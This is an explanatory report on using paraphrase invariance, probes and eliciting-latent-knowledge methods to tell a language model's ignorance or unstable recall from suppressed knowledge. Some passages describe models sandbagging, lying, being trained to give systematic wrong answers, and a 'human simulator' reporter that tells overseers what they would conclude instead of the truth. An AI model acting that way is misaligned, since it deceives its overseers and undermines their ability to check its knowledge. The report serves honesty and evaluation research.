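# Using paraphrase invariance to separate what a language model knows from what it says

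## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question when the wording changes. A paraphrase set is a group of wordings of one question or statement, checked to make sure they mean the same thing. A model shows paraphrase invariance when it gives the same answer, or the same degree of confidence, for every wording in the set. Failures of invariance make a model less dependable as an assistant. They may also help AI safety researchers find out what a model knows, since a model that answers correctly under one wording may also have known the answer when it got other wordings wrong.

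In an invented example, a model answers 1846 to both "In what year did astronomers discover Neptune?" and "What is the year of Neptune's discovery?", but answers 1612 to "When did an astronomer first see Neptune?" This pattern is common. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found conflicting answers in all 13 models tested. Four explanations fit the three replies in the example.

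- Ignorance: the model holds no date for Neptune and guesses. Two similar sentences happened to lead to the same guess.
- Unstable recall: the model holds 1846, but the third wording fails to bring it out, perhaps because "first see" leads the computation toward early telescopes. Nothing pushes the model to withhold the date.
- Suppression: the model holds 1846 and misstates it because of its training, its instructions or aims of its own. An operator may have told it to play a careless pupil, or it may be doing badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
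- A change of meaning: Galileo drew Neptune in his notes in 1612 and took it for a star. An astronomer had seen the planet more than two centuries before anyone discovered it, so all three replies are correct.

Only suppression involves hiding anything. Ignorance and unstable recall are easy to confuse when we see only a model's answers. As a rule of thumb for separating them, Faghih and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it answers at least one wording correctly, because a lucky guess is unlikely when the model must write its own answer. The chance of a lucky guess depends on the number of plausible answers and the number of tries. If a model guesses independently each time, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, it will get at least one of nine wordings right about 0.9% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, where each guess has an even chance, that rises to more than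 99%, so a single correct answer is almost no evidence that the model knows the fact.

### Reading a model from the inside

A model's answers are evidence of what it knows, and so are its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing those answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain how a model processes text with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computations called layers. From the last list it computes a probability for every possible next word, high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana".

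Real models have thousands of activations per word at each layer. Suppose there were only two, and that "Paris is in France" produced (2.1, 0.3) while "Paris is in Spain" produced (−1.8, 0.4). If the first number were positive for true statements in general and negative for false ones, it would carry information about truth.

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that reads such a property from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using one to judging from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. In the toy case, the probe only needs the first number. It can turn that number into a credence, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1 that a statement is true. The usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns 2.1 into 0.89 and −1.8 into 0.14. If the credence that Paris is in France is 0.89, the credence that it is not should be 0.11. These credences are the probe's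 outputs, and the model itself may or may not have any such degree of confidence.

Researchers often score probes and other detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. If a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviews an earlier lie detector that reached 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

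In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models further to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's error was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66. They then trained probes on Alice prompts only and applied them to Bob prompts. On the cases where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 would mean the probe tracked the correct answers, and 0 would mean it tracked Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. A model can therefore carry one answer in its activations while it outputs another, at least when researchers have built it to do so.

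### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in its general form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a building called the SmartVault, in which an AI guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and during one of these a robber might tamper with the camera and take the diamond. The predicted footage would still look fine, but the predictor could hardly have produced it without taking the tampering into account, so it has information that the people watching lack.

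To ask the model what it knows, Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in hard ones.

Two different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of linked variables. The person's network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network may instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator searches those points for the diamond and converts the result into the person's terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the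 footage to work out what a person would conclude, and reports that. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it in the vault, and the reporter is asked whether it is there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

The translator and the simulator give identical answers on every easy case, so the training data provide no reason to prefer the translator. If people mislabel a case, the simulator reproduces their mistake and scores better than the translator.

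*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. It replaces the human with any evaluator that rewards answers according to its own best guess. Suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it, and that the training method has no preference among systems that perform perfectly in training. The method may then produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest system, though the theorem does not establish how often this would happen. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, a related theorem shows that any fully capable system will be dishonest. Both results assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true of real systems.

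In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC advised entrants that better data would probably not be enough and that training would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. Much of the interest in probes comes from this idea.

A chatbot combines the predictor and the reporter in one network, and there are ordinary reasons not to rely on what it says. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a summary by a research group that works on the problem, points out that people often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the most truthful one. Most chatbots are then trained further on human ratings, which rewards answers that people like. To the extent that people like answers they already believe, this training favors the human simulator. A human simulator need not change its answer when the question is reworded, because a person fooled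 by the footage stays fooled under any wording.

### Knowledge, belief and lying

What it means for a machine to "know" something remains unsettled. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) finds no clear definition of the knowledge that language models might acquire, and proposes treating it as tacit knowledge, an internal structure that causes and explains what the model can do. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) starts from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief and treats belief as a matter of degree, which can be expressed as a credence.

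*Inside-Out* (2025) gives a definition that experimenters can apply directly. A model has hidden knowledge if some function of its internal state ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its outward behaviour. In three models, the internal ranking was more accurate by an average relative gap of 40%. The definition does not specify why the model fails to express the knowledge, so it covers both unstable recall and suppression. It also counts information that is present in the activations even if the model cannot use it. This report uses "latent knowledge" more narrowly, to mean information that a model holds and can use but does not reliably state.

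Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to a greater or lesser degree, to count as a belief. Accuracy requires that readings of the representation be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to be well informed, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Coherence requires that the readings fit together. A statement and its negation should get opposite verdicts, a method that works for "Paris is in France" should also work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and a rewording that preserves meaning should leave the reading unchanged. Uniformity requires that one way of reading the representation work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers. Use requires that the model rely on the representation in producing its output. A researcher can test for use by editing the activations.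 If pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood makes the model recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the model was relying on the representation to some extent.

Paraphrase invariance tests only one part of coherence, which is consistency under rewording. A model could pass and still fail on negations, accuracy or use. Passing also doesn't establish belief, because many other things stay the same under rewording, such as a representation of popular opinion. Failure is hard to interpret too, because the test applies to what a researcher reads off the model. If the reading changes between "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", the probe may be at fault while the model's own representation is unchanged.

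Even careful writers sometimes treat sentences with different meanings as equivalent. Herrmann and Levinstein's other example pairs "Seven is larger than two" with "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". The second wording claims less because it allows for equality, so a model could reasonably be a little more confident of it.

Some doubt that "belief" applies to language models. Murray Shanahan, for example, holds that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict the next item in a sequence. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth along the way. A model trained to predict text might also come to track the truth. The reply shows that belief is possible, but experiments must determine whether any given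 model has beliefs.

As language models have improved, experiments have given more support to the view that they have beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, treats a model as believing something when its answers to related questions agree, and finds that larger models pass this check more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that early models are poorly described as having beliefs, but that highly capable ones are coherent enough for the beliefs attributed to them to predict their behaviour. A sceptic can accept these results and still decline to call anything in a model a belief. That disagreement matters little to the study of rewording, provided that some stable internal state carries the answer and influences the output. Weaker models may lack such a state, in which case they have no knowledge to withhold.

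Cooney and colleagues adopt a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. In their example, a model that its developers have trained to say the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence by reflex, without internally representing it as false. A false statement can also be an honest mistake, as when a football referee, in an example from Friedl and colleagues, trusts a linesman's mistaken report and gives the wrong decision.

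Checking for a lie requires establishing what the model believes by some means other than what it says. Cooney and colleagues concede that this is circular, because any such means is already a kind of lie detector. Suppression is a broader category than lying. A model that replies "I don't know" when it does know has suppressed the answer, whether or not that counts as a lie.

### From unequal answers to a hidden one

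Paraphrases can serve as a test because they are true in exactly the same circumstances, so by the rules of probability they are equally probable. A model with a coherent view of a fact therefore has one credence, *c*, for every paraphrase in the set. If its replies to the paraphrases differ, at least one doesn't express *c* faithfully, and the cause must be something other than the model's view of the fact.

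The argument is valid, but either of its two premises can fail. The first is that the wordings have the same meaning, which they do not in the Neptune example. The second is that there is a single *c*. An ignorant model may have no settled view, only whatever each sentence evokes. Or its view may be nearly a tie. If it gives 1846 a credence of 0.36 and 1612 a credence of 0.35, moving 0.01 from the first to the second can change its answer even though its opinion has hardly changed. Credences, where researchers can get them, are therefore better evidence than answers alone.

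Even if we accept both premises, the conclusion doesn't imply that the model is hiding something. "Something other than the model's view of the fact" could be a failed retrieval or a habit of answering casual questions casually, as well as an instruction to deceive. To conclude that the model is hiding something, we would have to show that it held the right answer when it gave the wrong one, and that something was pushing it to misstate that answer. The mismatch shows neither, and it doesn't show which reply to trust. A model under pressure to misstate a fact may do so under most wordings and state it correctly under only one, so two answers of 1846 against one of 1612 don't establish that 1846 is correct.

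Suppression may also leave a model's answers the same across paraphrases. Rewording can reveal it only if the pressure toward the wrong answer varies with the wording. In the models that Mallen and colleagues built, the name "Bob" in the prompt triggers wrong answers, so there is little reason to expect the answer to change if the sum is rephrased but the name stays.

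## Writing rephrasings and measuring how answers change

Rewording a question tests a model only if the new wording keeps the original meaning. The rewording "When did an astronomer first see Neptune?" changed it. Researchers also need a way to score a whole set of answers at once, and a record of how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same.

### Building a paraphrase set

Faghih and colleagues ask GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite each question from a published benchmark. Each request includes a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or about tone, such as formal or casual. (A change of tone can also change a question's apparent purpose, for example by making a casual query sound like an exam, and a model that withholds answers might react to that.) The rewrites then go through three filters.

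1. A program counts the words that the paraphrase shares with the original and divides by the length of the shorter of the two. It drops any paraphrase that scores 0.8 or more. "In which year did astronomers discover Neptune?" shares six of its seven words with "In what year did astronomers discover Neptune?", so it scores 0.86 and goes.
2. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two questions ask for the same thing under the same assumptions, and answers yes or no.
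3. A separate model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies another, checks the implication in both directions, with a threshold of 0.75. One direction would not be enough, because "Seven is larger than two" implies the weaker "Two is smaller than or equal to seven".

Five annotators then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". The pairs came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The annotators agreed with the filters on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

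Those are good figures for single paraphrases, but errors accumulate over a set. If 5% of paraphrases drift in meaning, independently of one another, about 40% of ten-paraphrase sets will contain at least one that has drifted (1 − 0.95^10). On GSM8K the sets averaged 8.4 paraphrases, and if every disagreement with the annotators was a real drift, about half the sets contained at least one. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%, lowering the expected share of sets with a drifted paraphrase to roughly 16%.

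Weaker checks miss more paraphrases that change the question. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that rewording multiple-choice science questions lowered two models' accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points. The automatic checks tested only whether each paraphrase was non-empty, different from the original and long enough. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had added or lost information, so part of the drop may come from changed questions.

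Checking that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning does not catch every fault. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audits 400 machine-written paraphrases and finds one in which "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" has become "the remaining 3". The answer is the same, but the paraphrase leaves one less calculation to do. The audit also finds that the two paraphrases were identical for 69% of questions, so those questions had only one rewording each. The overlap filter that Faghih and colleagues use would miss these duplicates, because it compares each paraphrase only with the original. The change of meaning in the Neptune example is even harder to catch, because noticing it requires knowing about Galileo's notes.

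People write more varied paraphrases than models do. In *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) paid crowdworkers to reword 1,000 reasoning problems and kept 7,782 paraphrases after checking each one by hand. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, was less consistent on these paraphrases than on machine-written ones. Machine-written sets may therefore make models seem more consistent than they are with real users. Part of the difference could also come from the looser rule the crowdworkers followed, which let them turn "The man got a discount" into "The man saved 10% with a coupon". This change keeps the logic of the problem but adds a detail.

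*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an earlier resource that relied on experts. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, with paraphrases such as "*Seinfeld* premiered on ___" and "*Seinfeld* originally aired on ___". Annotators confirmed 95.5% of the paraphrases they saw. The models of the time filled in the blank from a fixed list of candidates, and the best model gave matching answers to 61% of pairs. Faghih and colleagues gave up some of that control to use full questions and free-form answers.

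### Scoring the answers

In this invented example, a model answers five questions, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases. Each time, it can be right, be wrong or decline to answer.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | 1.0 |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 0.4 |
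| 3 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | 0.6 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | declined | wrong | declined | 0.0 |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | right | right | 0.8 |

Nearly all measures in use come from counting rows or cells in such a table. The majority label below is the most common label across the five wordings.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Right answers to the original wording | 3 of 5, or 60% |
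| Average accuracy | Right answers to any wording | 14 of 25, or 56% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Questions whose majority label is "right" | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Any-correct accuracy | Questions with at least one right answer | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| All-correct accuracy | Questions with only right answers | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Mismatch rate | Questions whose original label differs from the majority label | 2 of 5, or 40% |
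| Flip rate, losing | Of the questions right at first, those whose majority label is not "right" | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Flip rate, gaining | Of the questions not right at first, those whose majority label is "right" | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Conflict rate | Questions with at least two different labels | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Paraphrastic consistency | Chance that two random wordings are both right or both not right | 0.74 |

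The model got question 2 right in its original wording but wrong by majority vote, and question 3 the other way round. These changes cancel out, leaving original and majority-vote accuracy both at 60%, so comparing only those two figures would hide the effect of rewording.

Srikanth and colleagues propose a measure called paraphrastic consistency. For a single question, it is the probability that the model answers both or neither of two randomly drawn wordings correctly. If the model answers a share θ of the wordings correctly, this probability is θ² + (1 − θ)². The five questions score 1, 0.52, 0.52, 1 and 0.68, for an average of 0.74.

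Paraphrastic consistency is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. For a model with average accuracy *A*, the score can't fall below 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*), and it reaches this floor when every question has the same share of right answers. The floor is 0.51 for the invented model. It is 0.82 for a model with 90% accuracy, so a model with that accuracy and a score of 0.82 would be as inconsistent as possible. The same score would be fairly good for a model with 50% accuracy, where the floor is 0.5.

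Srikanth and colleagues also use the shares to divide the variation in correctness into a part between questions, because some are harder than others, and a part within questions, which comes from rewording. The total is *A*(1 − *A*), or 0.246 in the example. The part within questions is the average of θ(1 − θ), or 0.128, so rewording accounts for 52% of the variation.

A model can be perfectly consistent without knowing any of the facts tested, because repeating one false answer under every wording would score 100% on consistency. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation, and it scored 100% on consistency but 23% on accuracy.

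All these measures depend somewhat on the number of wordings, and three depend on it heavily. As wordings are added, any-correct accuracy and the conflict rate can only rise or stay the same, while all-correct accuracy can only fall or stay the same. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires sets of the same size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tracks the number of distinct answers as a set grows from one wording to six, and treats a flat curve as a warning that the paraphrases may be trivially similar.

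Comparing only labels also misses shifts in probability that don't change the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give the example of a model whose probability for "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after an edit. The answer is still "yes", so a flip rate records no change. Researchers can compare a model's probabilities directly when they are available, and can do the same with a probe's scores on reworded statements.

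### Allowing for ordinary randomness

A chatbot may give two different answers to exactly the same prompt because it normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Faghih and colleagues remove this variation by always taking the most probable word, which corresponds to a temperature of zero.

Setting the temperature to zero may not remove all of the randomness. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models as judges of other text, all but one at temperature zero. Given the identical prompt twice, the models gave the same judgment between 63% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Some of the inconsistency that researchers attribute to wording could be this kind of noise, especially in models accessed through a company's servers.

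To separate the effect of wording from random variation in a model's answers, Bellibatlu and colleagues ask the model a question in two wordings, twice each. They measure how often answers to different wordings agree, then subtract how often answers to the same wording agree. In theory, if *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each possible answer under the two wordings, the expected difference is −½ Σ(*p* − *q*)².

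A model might answer 1846 with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another, and otherwise answer 1612. Two replies to different wordings then agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. Two replies to the same wording agree 82% of the time for the first wording and 52% for the second, an average of 67%. Rewording therefore lowers agreement by 9 points, and the other 33 points of disagreement would occur even if the wording stayed the same.

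On the task of judging whether a statement is factually correct, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 5.7 points on average. The subtraction works badly for erratic models, because their agreement is already low and can't fall much further, so they can look insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result when the model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

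In other settings, rewording the instruction changes the answer far more than repeating the same call does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 over ten identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction.

For open questions, the simplest baseline is to ask the original wording as many times as there are wordings in the set, at the same temperature, and compute every measure on both groups of answers. If any-correct accuracy is 70% with nine repeats and 72% with nine wordings, rewording has revealed almost nothing beyond what repeating the question reveals.

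Paraphrases can also serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of other changes to a prompt. When Yang and colleagues switched the patient's gender in medical questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording a sentence changed 14.1% of answers, so the result is not evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender. An experiment that adds a motive to lie and counts how many answers change needs the same baseline.

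### Results from thirteen models

Faghih and colleagues tested four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), two Llama models from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and seven Qwen models from Alibaba with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The newest models came out in spring 2025 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, so none is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

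Average accuracy rarely changed by more than about 5 points, and the largest change was 7.3. Individual answers changed much more, with mismatch rates of up to 23% and conflict rates of up to 47%. Selected results, in percent, show how much these figures vary by model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Any-correct | All-correct | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
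| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 7.6 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 37.4 | 7.0 | 23.1 |

Very small models had most of the highest mismatch rates. The highest was Qwen 3 0.6B's on MATH-500, where its answer changed from right to wrong on 14% of questions and from wrong to right on 9%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was 4.9% on MATH-500 and 3.1% on GSM8K.

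A mismatch need not involve a right answer. On TruthfulQA, the majority vote changed 23.1% of Qwen 3 1.7B's labels but left its accuracy the same. The flip rates imply that the model lost the right answer on 5.7% of questions, gained it on another 5.7%, and moved between being wrong and declining on the remaining 11.7%. The pattern is more extreme on SimpleQA, where the same model gave conflicting labels on 47% of questions but was right under at least one wording on only 2.4%. At least 44% of questions therefore had conflicting labels but no right answer under any wording. Such a model guesses under some wordings and declines under others, and this inconsistency is not a sign of hidden knowledge.

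The published conflict rates are probably too low. The rate for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA is 28%, but the model's any-correct and all-correct accuracies differ by 32 points, so at least 32% of the sets must mix right answers with others. The labels also treat all wrong answers as the same. When Faghih and colleagues counted different wrong numbers on GSM8K as separate answers, the chance that the answers to two wordings disagreed rose from 23% to 42% for Qwen 3 0.6B, but only from 8% to 10% for GPT-4.1.

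Bad paraphrases probably explain part of the GSM8K results. Average accuracy there fell by between 3.3 and 6.4 points for all 13 models, whether weak or strong. On TruthfulQA, where the annotators found far fewer faults, average accuracy rose for five models. Another possibility is that the models had seen the original GSM8K problems in training and did better on the familiar wording. But a few bad paraphrases in a set would leave the majority vote almost unchanged, and GPT-4.1's majority-vote accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

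Results with the stricter filter support this reading for the stronger models. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate on GSM8K dropped from 2.7% to 1.4%, while Llama 3 8B's fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faghih and colleagues' conclusion that their findings don't depend on the filter holds for the weaker models, but about half of the small effect for GPT-4.1-mini disappeared.

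Letting a model write out its reasoning first had mixed effects. For Qwen 3 8B, it cut the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA from 15.7% to 8.0% but raised it on SimpleQA from 16.3% to 20.2%. Extra reasoning may help a model recognize a misconception, but it does less to help it recall an isolated fact.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies came from crude scoring. They reworded the instructions and answer formats around each question in 12 ways. With a simple automatic scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%. When another language model graded Gemma 2's replies, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 wordings fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Faghih and colleagues avoid most of this problem by having four models grade the factual answers.

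The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Hua and colleagues' human-graded sample, the answers to 73% of questions were either all correct or all incorrect across 12 wordings. For GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, they found 88%. Faghih and colleagues' figures for the same model and benchmark imply 86%, even though that study reworded the questions themselves. That 86% consists mostly of questions the model never answered correctly (77.5% of all questions), and the model answered the other 8.4% correctly under every wording.

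More recent models still show the effect, at least in a narrower test. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the instruction to judge a factual statement, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same verdict 97.6% of the time, compared with 99.2% when they repeated the same prompt. The figures for Llama 3 8B were 88.4% and 99.8%. They kept the statement unchanged, so these results don't show how consistently the newer model recalls a fact when someone rewords the question about it.

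### What one right answer shows

Faghih and colleagues use the rule of thumb that one right answer shows knowledge, which makes any-correct accuracy an approximate upper bound on what a model knows. In defense of the rule, they point out that a model that knew only that France's capital was a city would have thousands to choose from, so it would be unlikely to guess Paris.

The argument fails for multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently each time, has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of getting at least one of ten tries right. Similar wordings tend to prompt similar guesses, which lowers the chance, down to 25% if the model makes the same guess every time. If the guesses were independent, requiring six right answers out of ten would keep the chance of a false positive near 2%.

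Many free-form questions lie between these cases. A model may know that a treaty dates from the 1920s without knowing the year, so each guess has about a one-in-ten chance of being right. When GPT-4.1 failed the original wording of a SimpleQA question, at least one paraphrase got the right answer 20.4% of the time. If each set held eight paraphrases, independent guesses that were each right about one time in 36 would produce the same figure. On TruthfulQA the figure was 44.8%, which would take guesses that were right about one time in 14. Many TruthfulQA questions have only a few plausible answers, such as a popular myth and its denial. On SimpleQA, even one in 36 is much better than a blind guess among thousands of names or dates, so GPT-4.1 probably held some relevant information, though perhaps not the answer.

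A simple correction takes guessing into account. Let *k* be the share of questions whose answer the model knows and can produce under at least one wording. Let *g* be the chance that a single guess is right on the others, and *n* the number of wordings. Guessing then succeeds at least once with probability *c* = 1 − (1 − *g*)^*n*, and any-correct accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives

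*k* = (any-correct accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Suppose a model has an any-correct accuracy of 60% over ten wordings. If *g* is one in a thousand, *k* is also about 60%. If *g* is one in twenty, *k* falls to 33%. If *g* is one in four, as when guessing among four options, even an any-correct accuracy of 97% gives a *k* of only 47%. Cohen's kappa, a standard way to discount chance agreement between two judges, has the same form. Bellibatlu and colleagues report it because a judge that nearly always answers "yes" will agree with itself whatever it reads.

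Estimating *g* is difficult. One way is to compare a model's ten replies about one treaty with the date of another. This measures how often the model hits a date by accident, but it won't detect partial knowledge of the particular treaty. Researchers can look for that in the wrong answers. If a model gives 1923, 1925 and 1928 before arriving at 1926, it was probably guessing within a decade. If it gives 1926 under eight wordings and declines to answer under two, it probably knew the date.

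Computing any-correct accuracy also requires the answer key, which limits its use for finding out what a model knows. Taking the majority vote across wordings doesn't require the key, but it recovers almost none of the additional correct answers. On SimpleQA, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 38.3% to 38.4% and lowered GPT-4o's from 19.8% to 16.3%, although at least one wording had produced the right answer on 49% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 31% for GPT-4o.

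### Letting the model rephrase the question

Faghih and colleagues tried another way to recover answers without an answer key. In their method, called self-paraphrasing, the model writes several paraphrases of the question, then uses them as context to give one final answer. They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA and report that the share of correct answers rose for six of them.

That share leaves out what happened to the wrong answers. The table gives percentages for three of the models, before and after. The last column is the percentage of attempted answers that were correct.

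| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 18.9 → 15.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44.1 → 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45.0 → 49.3 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted far more questions after self-paraphrasing, even though it was prompted to say when it didn't know the answer. It gained about nine wrong answers for each correct one, so declining had usually been the better choice. The paraphrases may have helped it recall a few facts, but they mainly made it more likely to guess. Five other models also gave more correct answers, and three of them, like GPT-3.5 Turbo, became less accurate on the questions they attempted.

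The strongest evidence for the method comes from GPT-4.1. Its correct answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong ones by only 0.2, as would be expected if the paraphrases had helped it retrieve facts. The gain is much smaller than the 11-point gap between its original and any-correct accuracy on SimpleQA. GPT-4o instead declined to answer more often. It is the only model that got worse by the measure Faghih and colleagues use, but a larger share of the answers it gave were correct.

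A useful control would be a prompt that encourages the model to answer when unsure but doesn't mention paraphrases. If GPT-3.5 Turbo again reached 12% correct and 68% wrong, the gain would not have come from rephrasing.

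## Telling ignorance, unstable recall and suppression apart

Faghih and colleagues conclude that a model knows a fact when it gives one right answer among several wrong ones. People who build hallucination detectors, programs that flag fluent but false statements, usually take the same pattern as a sign that the model doesn't know the fact. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that was asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" (a cancer drug) several times under identical instructions. It sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They attribute such arbitrary errors to a lack of knowledge, whereas Faghih and colleagues' rule of thumb would credit the model with knowing the fact.

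The two readings serve different purposes. A detector judges whether a particular reply is likely to be wrong, and replies that change between tries often are. The rule of thumb is about what the model knows. Neither reading shows whether something caused the model to misreport that knowledge.

### Inconsistency as a warning of error

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps.

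1. They put one question to the model ten times, at a temperature of 1.
2. They group the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if GPT-3.5 judges that each implies the other, given the question.
3. They compute −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the probability. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of replies in each group works about as well.

Suppose six of ten replies date Neptune's discovery to 1846, three to 1612 and one to 1781. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. For ten replies, it ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when each has a different meaning.

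Without the grouping step, "1846" and "It was in 1846" would count as different answers. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds spread inside models both over different answers and over different ways of writing the same answer. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. A probe trained to predict whether the model had answered correctly reached 0.687.

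Semantic entropy keeps the question's wording fixed, so it misses an error that the model repeats whenever it sees that wording. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 3691, which is prime. The model answered no and gave false factors each time it was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", but it answered yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?"

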